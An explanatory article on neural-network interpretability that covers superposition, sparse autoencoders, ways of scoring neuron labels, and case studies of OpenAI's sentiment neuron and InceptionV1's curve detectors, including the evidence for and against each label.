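# Famous interpretable neurons and features, and how they held up under testing

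## What it means for a neuron or feature to stand for a concept

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks work by examining the numbers inside them. A trained network turns each input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and nobody wrote the individual steps by hand. Researchers have often picked out a single number in that chain and named it. The best-known examples include a neuron for the sentiment of product reviews, neurons for curves, a neuron for Spider-Man and a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. If the names are accurate, people could use them to check a model for dangerous behaviour or to change what it does. But "Spider-Man neuron" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for the others.

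### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer of the network, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. In a common design, it then replaces any negative total with zero, a step called ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when this is above zero. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 give an activation of 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a total of about −3.02, so its activation is zero. A language model repeats this calculation at every token (a word or piece of a word), and many image networks repeat it at every position in the picture.

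Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one concept, but many are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated ones. *Feature Visualization* (Olah and colleagues, 2017) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

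A network may represent a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations rather than as a single neuron. In a layer with 512 neurons, the activations form a point in a 512-dimensional space, and any direction in that space could correspond to a concept. Researchers call such a direction a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), two features present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce the activations $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are their directions. A monosemantic neuron is a feature that lies along one axis. "Unit" can refer to either a neuron or a feature. The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues did not want to limit the term to properties that humans understand, since a network might discover something that people have not. They instead used it for properties that a sufficiently large network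 would reliably give a neuron of their own, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

A network probably has too many concepts to give each one its own neuron. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which is called superposition. This causes interference, where one active feature makes others appear slightly active too.

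Elhage and colleagues observed this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a regular pentagon. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference is tolerable only if few features are active at once. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), there must be far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of them.

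Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each of which is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model's average error (its cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two unrelated contexts, the error drops to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

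### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover the features from the first network's activations. It has two layers. The encoder reads the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each of $F$ features, where $F$ is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in $\mathbf{x}$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

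The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations as a weighted sum of feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, plus a constant $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many activation vectors:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

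The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, without making the SAE any sparser.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this version to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The paper's largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. An SAE feature therefore approximates something in the model, whereas a neuron is part of the model. Training involves no concept labels, so each feature comes out with only an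 index number, and somebody still has to work out what it stands for.

### Where the labels come from

The usual method is to run the network over a large dataset, sort the inputs by how strongly they make the unit fire, and read those at the top of the list, called the unit's top examples. Language models can do the reading. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 the top 20 for each neuron. They then had a language model predict the neuron's activations from the label alone. A label's automated interpretability score measures how well such predictions match the real activations.

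Feature visualization, common in work on image networks, needs no dataset. The researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit but looks like nothing recognisable, so practitioners might, for example, penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels or shift and rotate the image slightly at each step. The method can separate what causes a unit to fire from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a similar method for text, in which a model takes a feature's direction and writes text to activate it. The best of eight attempts made the feature fire for 89% of 512 features, and for 31% it produced a stronger activation than any found in 10 million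 tokens of ordinary text.

Both methods rely on extreme activations, which can be a poor guide to weaker ones. In a mild case from Olah and colleagues, the optimised image for one neuron seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated several different images for the neuron, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. One of the photographs that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. In language models, *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that when a feature has one dominant meaning and a weaker second one, labels based on top examples almost always capture only the dominant one. Top examples also change with the dataset.

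Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, make a more fundamental objection to feature visualization. They built a network with a unit that responds to feathers in real photographs but whose visualization shows a donut. Because this required deliberate tampering, they also tested an ordinary image classifier. They took the units that stand for its output classes, such as "cat", and fed each unit's visualization back through the network. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualization's activations resembled those for real images of the same class no more than activations for images of unrelated classes did. They also proved that knowing a unit's maximum and minimum, and the inputs that produce them, guarantees almost nothing about its response to other inputs, not even whether a new input will land nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

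The proof is about what can be guaranteed, and a particular unit may well behave more smoothly than the worst case. The only way to find out is to examine how that unit responds. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, did this by sampling images from across a neuron's whole range of activations, including weak ones.

### Five claims in one label

Someone who calls a unit a "bridge unit" may be claiming any of five things: that bridges are present when it fires (specificity), that it fires when bridges are present (sensitivity), that it has no unrelated second meaning (purity), that it affects the network's output as the label predicts (causal effect), or that it is typical of the network's units (representativeness).

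Specificity and sensitivity have simple formulas. For each token $i$ in some text, let $a_i$ be the unit's activation, let $f_i$ be 1 if the unit fires and 0 if not, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Then:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\sum_i f_i c_i}{\sum_i f_i} \qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_i f_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why a label needs both. Suppose a neuron sees pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires on the first three. The label "animal" has a specificity of 100%, because every firing is on an animal, but a sensitivity of only 50%. The label "dog" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 67%. Only "pet" scores 100% on both. (In the original papers the names can be confusing. Oikarinen and colleagues call specificity "recall" and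 sensitivity "precision", because they treat the label as a prediction of the firing. So do Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.)

Top examples show how specific a neuron or feature is only at high activations. They cannot show that a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this by taking correct labels and extending each one to random extra inputs until it covered twice as many inputs as it should. A score based only on strongly activating inputs did not drop for any neuron.

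Weak firings raise another problem: should a barely active unit count as much as a strongly active one? Cammarata and colleagues suggested weighting each firing by its strength, which leads to a third measure:

$$\text{activation-weighted specificity} = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

These numbers can differ widely. Suppose a "bridge" unit fires on 1,000 tokens of a text. Its 20 strongest firings are all on bridge tokens, but only 400 of the 1,000 are. Those 400 carry 85% of the total activation. The text contains 500 bridge tokens.

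| What someone measures | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge tokens among the top 20 | 20 / 20 | 100% |
| Activation-weighted specificity | bridge share of total activation | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 400 / 500 | 80% |
| Specificity | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |

Judging by the top 20 firings, the label looks perfect, but most of the unit's firings are on tokens that have nothing to do with bridges. Whether 40% or 85% is the better figure depends on the purpose. The 85% weights firings by strength, and the average firing on a bridge token is 8.5 times as strong as the average firing elsewhere. That weighting is useful if strong firings affect the output more, as they presumably do. Bricken and colleagues can defend this assumption for their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is close to proportional to its activation, but they concede that the argument is not conclusive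 for larger models. The 40% would matter more to someone who wanted to use the unit to detect bridges, since six detections in ten would be false. Ignoring weak firings would help, but the detector would probably miss more bridges.

Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure, because it requires examples of the concept chosen without looking at the unit. Templeton and colleagues said they had struggled to measure it rigorously at scale. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, have a language model write new texts that resemble a feature's activating examples, and count how many make the feature fire. Their method doesn't use the feature's label, so a bad label cannot make a good feature look unreliable. But bad labels are common enough that labels need testing too. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs"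 that did not fire on texts written to fit that label. It actually fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

None of these figures establishes purity. If the invented unit's other 600 firings are on ferries, towers and other landmarks near the bridge, it has one meaning with imprecise boundaries. If they are on cake recipes, it has two meanings, but the table would be the same. Somebody has to read the weaker firings and judge whether they belong with the strong ones, and that judgement is somewhat open to interpretation. Cammarata and colleagues, for instance, count weak responses to straight edges and angles as a natural by-product of detecting curves.

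A unit's firing could track a concept perfectly without affecting the network's output, which is why Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a network *encodes* from information that it *uses*. Testing for use requires intervening on the unit. In ablation, the researcher removes the unit or fixes it at a constant and sees what changes. In steering, the researcher forces it to a chosen value, often a high one. A unit may change the output when steered, yet ablating it may have little effect because other units carry the same information. Huang and colleagues propose a stricter test. For example, a researcher could give a model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replace one neuron's activation with the value it takes when the prompt has a different year. If that neuron carries the year, the answer should change to fit the other prompt.

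Showing that a unit is representative of the whole network requires a random sample of units, however thoroughly that one unit has been studied. Researchers tend to showcase units that are easy to study, and the more careful ones say so. Bricken and colleagues call the features they examine in detail "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", and Templeton and colleagues write that theirs are "not intended to be a representative example" of the rest.

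## The sentiment neuron in a model of Amazon reviews

In April 2017, OpenAI announced that one neuron in a language model tracked whether a review was positive or negative. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes how the model was trained only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels marking which were favourable. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) described the neuron as containing "almost all of the sentiment signal". This turned out to be nearly right if it means that the neuron alone is enough to tell a good review from a bad one, but wrong if it means that the rest of the network carries little information about sentiment.

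### Finding the neuron

The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design than the transformers behind most current language models. It reads a text one character at a time and keeps a memory of 4,096 numbers, which are its neurons. After each character, it updates every neuron's value $c$:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is a proposed new value, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are "gates" between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add. A neuron can therefore hold information over a long stretch of text. All three quantities depend on the latest character and on the previous outputs of all 4,096 neurons, so each neuron can also affect every other neuron. A neuron's value can be negative, so one neuron can represent a scale from bad to good.

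Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through the finished model, recorded the values of its 4,096 neurons after the last character, and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier gives each neuron a weight and predicts "positive" if the weighted sum is high enough. It reached 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, where the previous best was 90.2%. The training method favoured classifiers that rely on few neurons, and this one relied on so few that the researchers looked at them individually. On full-length film reviews from IMDB, one neuron's final values fell into two clearly separated groups, and a simple cutoff on that neuron classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. A classifier with all 4,096 neurons got 92.88%.

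OpenAI also plotted the neuron's value character by character. The value changed sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", but it also changed at the ends of phrases and sentences. In a sentence ending "got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment. This suggests that the neuron responds to more than emotive words.

A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* describes a second model whose best single neuron scored 92.42% on IMDB, so the result was not limited to one training run. The researchers chose favourable training data, though. They used product reviews because they wanted a model that was good at sentiment, and knowing whether a review is positive probably helps a lot in predicting its text. OpenAI acknowledged that the model struggled more as texts became less like reviews.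 The tests of the neuron itself all used reviews, so they can't show whether it has unrelated meanings in other kinds of text.

### Fixing the neuron's value

Radford and colleagues then had the model write reviews while they held the neuron at +1 or −1. This technique is called steering, and Anthropic later used it on its Golden Gate Bridge feature. One review written at +1 began "Best hammock ever!" and one written at −1 ended "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, and one opened with "Great little item." The researchers thought this might reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

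OpenAI's evidence for calling the neuron a "direct dial" for sentiment was five sample reviews for each setting, with no count of how often setting the neuron produced the intended sentiment. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. They gave a model of the same type 1,000 real reviews from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp, and had it write 20 new reviews based on each. A separate classifier then checked whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original. On Amazon, fixing the sentiment neuron at the right value raised the share of matches from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp, the share went from 71.0% to 70.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

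So the neuron did influence the output on Amazon, but even there about three in ten generated reviews had the wrong sentiment. Although OpenAI's original model may respond more strongly than the implementation Adelani and colleagues used, "direct dial" seems to overstate the neuron's control over sentiment.

### Deleting the neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether a classifier needs the neuron. They trained their own copy of the model and again found a strongly predictive neuron, although its positive and negative ends were reversed. Then, using OpenAI's original weights, they trained classifiers on all the neurons, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. Besides SST and IMDB, they used short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (MR) and customer product reviews (CR). The table gives each classifier's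 accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | All neurons | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| MR | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| CR | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 percentage points. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, and Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the neuron hinders the classifier there. The rise is weak evidence for this, since it amounts to about two sentences in a test set of roughly 2,000.

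The neuron also did well by itself, especially on IMDB, the dataset behind the original claim. On the three sets of shorter reviews, it was about 3 points less accurate than the full classifier. On SST, the error rate rose from 8.24% to 11.48%, or about 39% more mistakes.

A unit is *sufficient* for a task if it is enough on its own, and *necessary* if the task fails without it. If two neurons carry identical copies of some information, neither is necessary, even though each is sufficient. The sentiment neuron is nearly sufficient for classifying reviews, but it isn't necessary, because the deletion test shows that the other neurons contain most of the same information. Radford and colleagues had inferred from the 0.58-point gap on IMDB that this neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment, but the gap only shows that the other neurons add little to what this one provides.

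Information about sentiment is spread widely across the model's neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron alone. Only about one in 41 of these random sets would include the sentiment neuron, so it can't explain the result. The comparison favours the random sets, though, because a classifier with 100 inputs can combine many weak signals. The researchers also removed neurons one at a time, starting with the highest-weighted, and about 100 were left when accuracy fell to the sentiment neuron's level. A neuron that matches about 100 others is still unusual, although they report that a few other single neurons rivalled it.

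The deletion test also doesn't show whether the language model needs the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron from the classifier's inputs and trained a new classifier, but the language model still ran with the neuron in place. The neuron could affect all the others after every character, so some of the sentiment information in the other neurons may have come through it. To test whether the model needs the neuron when it writes, a researcher would have to fix it at a neutral value in the running model and see whether the reviews lose their sentiment or the predictions get worse. Neither team reports doing this.

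*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes ablation followed by retraining, which tests whether a neuron is necessary for *learning* a task, from ablation without retraining, which tests whether it is necessary for *using* information the model already has. Without retraining, ablating neurons associated with the "agent" of a sentence (whoever performs the action) lowered performance by 9.4% in a small version of GPT-2 but only 0.8% in a medium one. The deletion test on the sentiment neuron is closer to a mild form of ablation with retraining, since only the classifier was retrained.

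Donnelly and Roegiest saw their result as agreeing with Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who did ablate neurons in running networks. They worked with image classifiers and measured how strongly each neuron preferred one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

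Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A neuron scores 1 if it fires for only one class and 0 if it responds equally to every class. If selective neurons were especially important, ablating them should do more damage. The correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in one for small photographs, where ablating the more selective neurons tended to do less damage.

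This is a good reason not to assume that an easily labelled neuron is important, but it is weak evidence about the sentiment neuron. Morcos and colleagues studied selectivity for image classes and noted that their results might not extend to other features. Their main test removed one neuron at a time, which can make a neuron look unimportant when others duplicate it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this objection and cites work that removed several neurons together and suggested that selectivity does help.

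### One word at the end of a review

Donnelly and Roegiest also tried to fool the classifier by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review. On SST, this lowered the accuracy of the classifier that used the final state from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, a single positive word made little difference, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. A classifier that used each neuron's average over the whole text was much less affected. With "Wonderful" added, its accuracy on SST was 89.13%, slightly above its normal 88.03%.

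The attacked classifier used all 4,096 neurons, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to the sentiment neuron. The added word probably changed its value too, because the neuron responds sharply to words like "best". That would be consistent with Radford and colleagues' description of the neuron as a running estimate of *local* sentiment, since a text that has just ended in "Wonderful" is locally positive. But if the neuron's final value were used to measure the reviewer's overall verdict, it would be easy to manipulate. Radford and colleagues had already suspected that the model relies mainly on the last few sentences of a long document.

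### Sentiment as a direction across neurons

In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) removed sentiment from transformer models as the models ran, by removing a direction in the activations rather than a neuron. To find the direction, they filled a template for short film reviews with positive or negative adjectives and looked for the direction that best separated the resulting activations. They found similar directions with several methods.

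They then tested the model Pythia-2.8b on SST sentences that it normally classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. When they replaced the value along the sentiment direction with its average, at every token and in every layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%. Doing the same with random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. On IMDB reviews, removing the sentiment direction lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%. The direction is close to necessary for these models on this task, which nobody has shown for the sentiment neuron.

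Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy on SST to 82%, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but the model apparently stores a summary of the preceding words there.

The direction did less well when Tigges and colleagues tried to reverse a model's answers. They paired positive sentences with negative ones and swapped only the value along the direction, in a single layer of a smaller Pythia model. This flipped 53.5% of the model's predictions. They had found that direction by searching for the one with the largest effect on the output, a method they warn risks overfitting. A direction found by simple clustering flipped 14.8%, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. They also suspect that the direction could split into several more specific kinds of sentiment.

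In GPT-2, the individual neurons that contribute most to the sentiment direction seem to have narrower roles. One responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "would not hesitate", and another to negative words after contractions such as "didn't". The LSTM's sentiment neuron is also a direction, but it lies along a single neuron's axis. Radford and colleagues guessed, but did not test, that this was because an LSTM's gates act on each neuron separately, which might make the network more likely to represent a concept with a single neuron.

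More recent work has mostly continued to study directions. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a positive–negative direction from three language models lowered their accuracy on sentiment by 5 to 37 percentage points, while removing random directions of the same size barely lowered it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses a stricter test, comparing each direction with the strongest of 50 random ones. A positive–negative direction derived from emotions failed this test until the researchers removed noise from it. A direction trained on sentiment labels had the largest effect throughout.

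Individual neurons still matter in some of this work. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranked the neurons in each layer by their contribution to a particular emotion and set the top ones to zero. Zeroing the top two to four per layer caused most of the drop in the model's emotion score, and zeroing as many as 128 per layer added little. But these neurons are still a group spread over every layer, and the score measures the model's internal activations rather than the emotion in the text it writes.

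## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Three years after OpenAI published only a handful of tests of its sentiment neuron, its researchers spent months studying ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google had trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues argued that each neuron detects curves facing a particular direction. Later work has mostly supported the label, but researchers have also found that the ten neurons are an incomplete set and raised some doubt about whether the network represents curves as a collection of separate detectors.

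### Why start with curves

Researchers disagreed about whether neural networks contain meaningful units. Several papers had reported detectors for eyes, heads and cars, but sceptics doubted that these labels described what the units did. Cammarata and colleagues wanted an example that a sceptic could check. Most researchers already accepted that the first layer of an image network contains edge detectors, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges. Curves are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can control their orientation and radius exactly. Curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace their connections back to the input.

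Finding curves reliably in photographs is hard for conventional computer vision, and nobody had trained InceptionV1 to do it. If the network had learned to detect curves anyway, that would be some evidence that networks form meaningful units even when training doesn't directly reward them.

Cammarata and colleagues thought it was fairly easy to show that a curve is present when one of these neurons fires strongly. They made four further claims, which they expected to be more contentious:

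- **Causality:** the neurons fire because of curves, and not because of something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- **Generality:** they respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the colour, brightness or texture, and over a wide range of radii.
- **Purity:** they have no meaningful second function.
- **Family:** together, they cover all orientations.

"Causality" here refers to what makes a neuron fire. None of the four claims is about how the network uses the neuron's output, so the evidence for them can't show how much InceptionV1's classifications depend on curve detectors.

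### Photographs that activate neuron 3b:379

Some of the tests required much manual work, so the researchers concentrated on one neuron, number 379 in the network's fifth layer, which they call 3b. InceptionV1 applies each neuron at many positions in an image, and 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases. Its average value before the ReLU step is about −200. Strong firings are much rarer, since the number of cases falls exponentially as the activation rises.

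The researchers sampled images from the whole range, including negative totals. Images with the highest activations contained curves like the one in the neuron's feature visualization. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned. Images near zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs. Curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation suppressed the neuron and produced the most negative totals, so it isn't simply responding to any strong shape.

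Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand, a fixed number from each band of activation, without seeing their activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off) and unrelated images. The four groups separated cleanly by activation, but the "unrelated" group included many images that made the neuron fire.

Some of these may have been labelling mistakes. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and found it hard to tell a faint curve from an illusion. The team therefore used attribution, a method for working out which inputs made a neuron fire. They multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to 3b:379 to get its contribution to the total, then generated an image to represent the contributions. Many of the "unrelated" images turned out to contain subtle curves. The photographs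 that most strongly activated the neuron included many of clocks, and attribution indicated that the neuron was responding to their curves.

The researchers concluded that 3b:379 was sometimes better than a human at spotting curves. That may be true, but the attribution they used to check it is not very independent evidence. The neuron gets much of its input from line and curve neurons in the previous layer, so an image of its inputs will probably look somewhat curved whatever the photograph contains. Having a second person label the same photographs would have been more convincing.

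Taking similar numbers of images from every band also hid how rare strong firings are. When the researchers weighted the bands by how often they occur in the dataset, strong firings were too rare to see on the graph. Most images that counted as curves now fell where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The researchers acknowledged that this looks bad for the neuron's sensitivity.

"Curve Detectors" does not include a precision-recall curve, which would have shown the trade-off between specificity and sensitivity at different cutoffs. The reason given is that labelling errors among the silent cases would dominate the result. Suppose, for example, that 100 out of 100,000 image patches contain a clear curve with the right orientation, and that the neuron fires on all 100 and is silent on 89,000 others. If the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1% of those 89,000, this adds 890 apparent misses,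 and the measured sensitivity drops from 100% to about 10%. The argument is reasonable, but without this measurement nobody knows what share of the curves in ordinary photographs the neuron detects.

The researchers weighted each firing by its strength to measure the neuron's activation-weighted specificity. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total activation. The other 45% came from images that the labeller did not consider even imperfect curves, which the researchers attributed to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. The purity claim depends on there being no second concept among these images, but the researchers said only that any second function would have to be rare.

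### Drawn curves and angles

Photographs don't come with measurements of the curves in them, so it is hard to test how generally the neurons respond to curves. The researchers began by rotating photographs. As an image turned away from one neuron's preferred orientation, that neuron's activation fell along a roughly bell-shaped curve, and another neuron in the family became more active.

The researchers then drew their own curves, varying the orientation and radius. Artificial inputs like these, called synthetic stimuli, are common in research on animal vision. The simple drawings activated the neurons strongly, and some raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour of a curve or filling in the shape made little difference. Tighter curves activated a neuron over a wider range of orientations, which makes sense because a tight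 curve turns through more directions. The range runs from a straight line, which has no curve orientation, to a full circle, which has all of them.

The neurons also responded somewhat to straight edges, so they might have been detecting any shape with edges in roughly the right directions. To test this, the researchers drew pairs of straight lines that met at an angle. A neuron responded when either line matched part of the curve it was tuned to, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. When the researchers rounded the corner in stages, the strongest response increased at each stage. This is good evidence that the neurons are tuned to curves rather than angles, and that their weak responses to edges are a by-product of how they detect curves.

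The drawings also showed that barely visible changes to a curve's orientation or radius could change a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues described the neurons as "fragile and non-robust" and said they had seen the same problem in other neurons, including some as early as the second layer. They had varied only two properties of the drawings, so they expected changes to individual pixels to reveal worse problems. The generality claim therefore holds for the overall pattern of responses, but a neuron may not respond strongly to a particular curve.

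The neurons also respond, oddly, to small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers found this in curve detectors from several networks, including ones trained on photographs of places, and didn't know the cause. They suggested that many important curves may have such lines, as on wheels with spokes or clocks with marks around the rim, or that the response may be a side effect of how the network builds the detectors. They also suggested that it might help the network detect fur, which would be a kind of second function.

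### A unit that fits the drawings but not the photographs

Testing a neuron with drawings alone can be misleading, as an earlier study of a different network shows. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, examined 22,096 units in AlexNet, an older image classifier. They used the same 362 images of simple shapes that Pasupathy had previously shown to monkeys while recording neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on the edge of an object, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The model for this behaviour multiplies two bell-shaped curves:

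$$\text{response} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the curvature of a piece of the boundary and $a$ is its angle from the centre of the shape. The unit responds most strongly to curvature $\mu_c$ at angle $\mu_a$, and the two $\sigma$ values set how selective it is.

Many AlexNet units fitted this model about as well as good examples of V4 neurons did. In an untrained copy of the network, only 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 between the model's predictions and their responses, and none reached the best values in the trained network. So the network's design alone does not explain the result.

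One unit in AlexNet's second layer, Conv2-113, had a correlation of 0.78. According to the model, it preferred a sharp point at the upper left of a shape, and the eight shapes that activated it most all had one. But the photographs that activated it most contained lines at a particular orientation, whether or not they were on the edge of an object. The shapes with a point at the upper left also had long edges at that orientation. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but its responses to individual shapes had almost no correlation with its earlier ones. A researcher who tested only centred shapes would have wrongly labelled the unit a detector of sharp points at the upper left.

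The photographs that activated units in the third to fifth layers were more often consistent with a preference for part of an object's outline, such as the rounded underside of a dog's paw, and several units seemed to detect whole circles. This was a visual judgement about the ten units in each layer that best matched V4. In the final layer, the best photograph activated such units more than eight times as strongly as the best shape, presumably because those units also depend on texture and colour.

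Cammarata and colleagues avoided this mistake with 3b:379 because they used both photographs and drawings, and the two sets of results agreed. They did less hand-labelling for the other nine neurons, but expected the results to apply to the whole family.

### Whether the causality claim needs feature visualization

Cammarata and colleagues based their causality claim mainly on feature visualization and attribution. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when they added a term that rewarded variety in the images. They reasoned that curves must cause a neuron to fire if maximizing its activation produces a curve. They also took the lack of variety as strong evidence of purity, since visualizing a neuron that responded equally strongly to two concepts should sometimes produce each of them.

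Geirhos and colleagues challenge this kind of evidence, and did some of their experiments on InceptionV1 itself. They rearranged the visualizations of every unit in its final layer, so that each unit showed another unit's picture, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The method relies on an added unit that distinguishes photographs from artificial visualizations, which it did correctly 99.49% of the time. A network can easily treat the two differently because they are so unalike.

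The curve neurons have not been tampered with in this way, and Geirhos and colleagues did not test them. Their check on the unmodified network covered only the units for its output classes, so we can't infer from it whether the visualization of an early neuron such as 3b:379 is misleading. They also proved that knowing a unit's extremes guarantees little about its other responses. This proof is more relevant because it applies to any unit that might be a complicated function of its input, and it covers top examples as well as visualizations.

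The objection weakens part of the case for causality and, to a lesser extent, purity. It hardly affects generality or the family claim, which rely on drawings and rotated photographs. Drawings are also better evidence for causality than the visualizations are. A curve drawn on a plain background has no clock face or wheel around it, so if the neuron fires, the curve must be responsible. The hand-labelled photographs make it unlikely that 3b:379 responds differently to drawings and photographs, as AlexNet's Conv2-113 seemed to.

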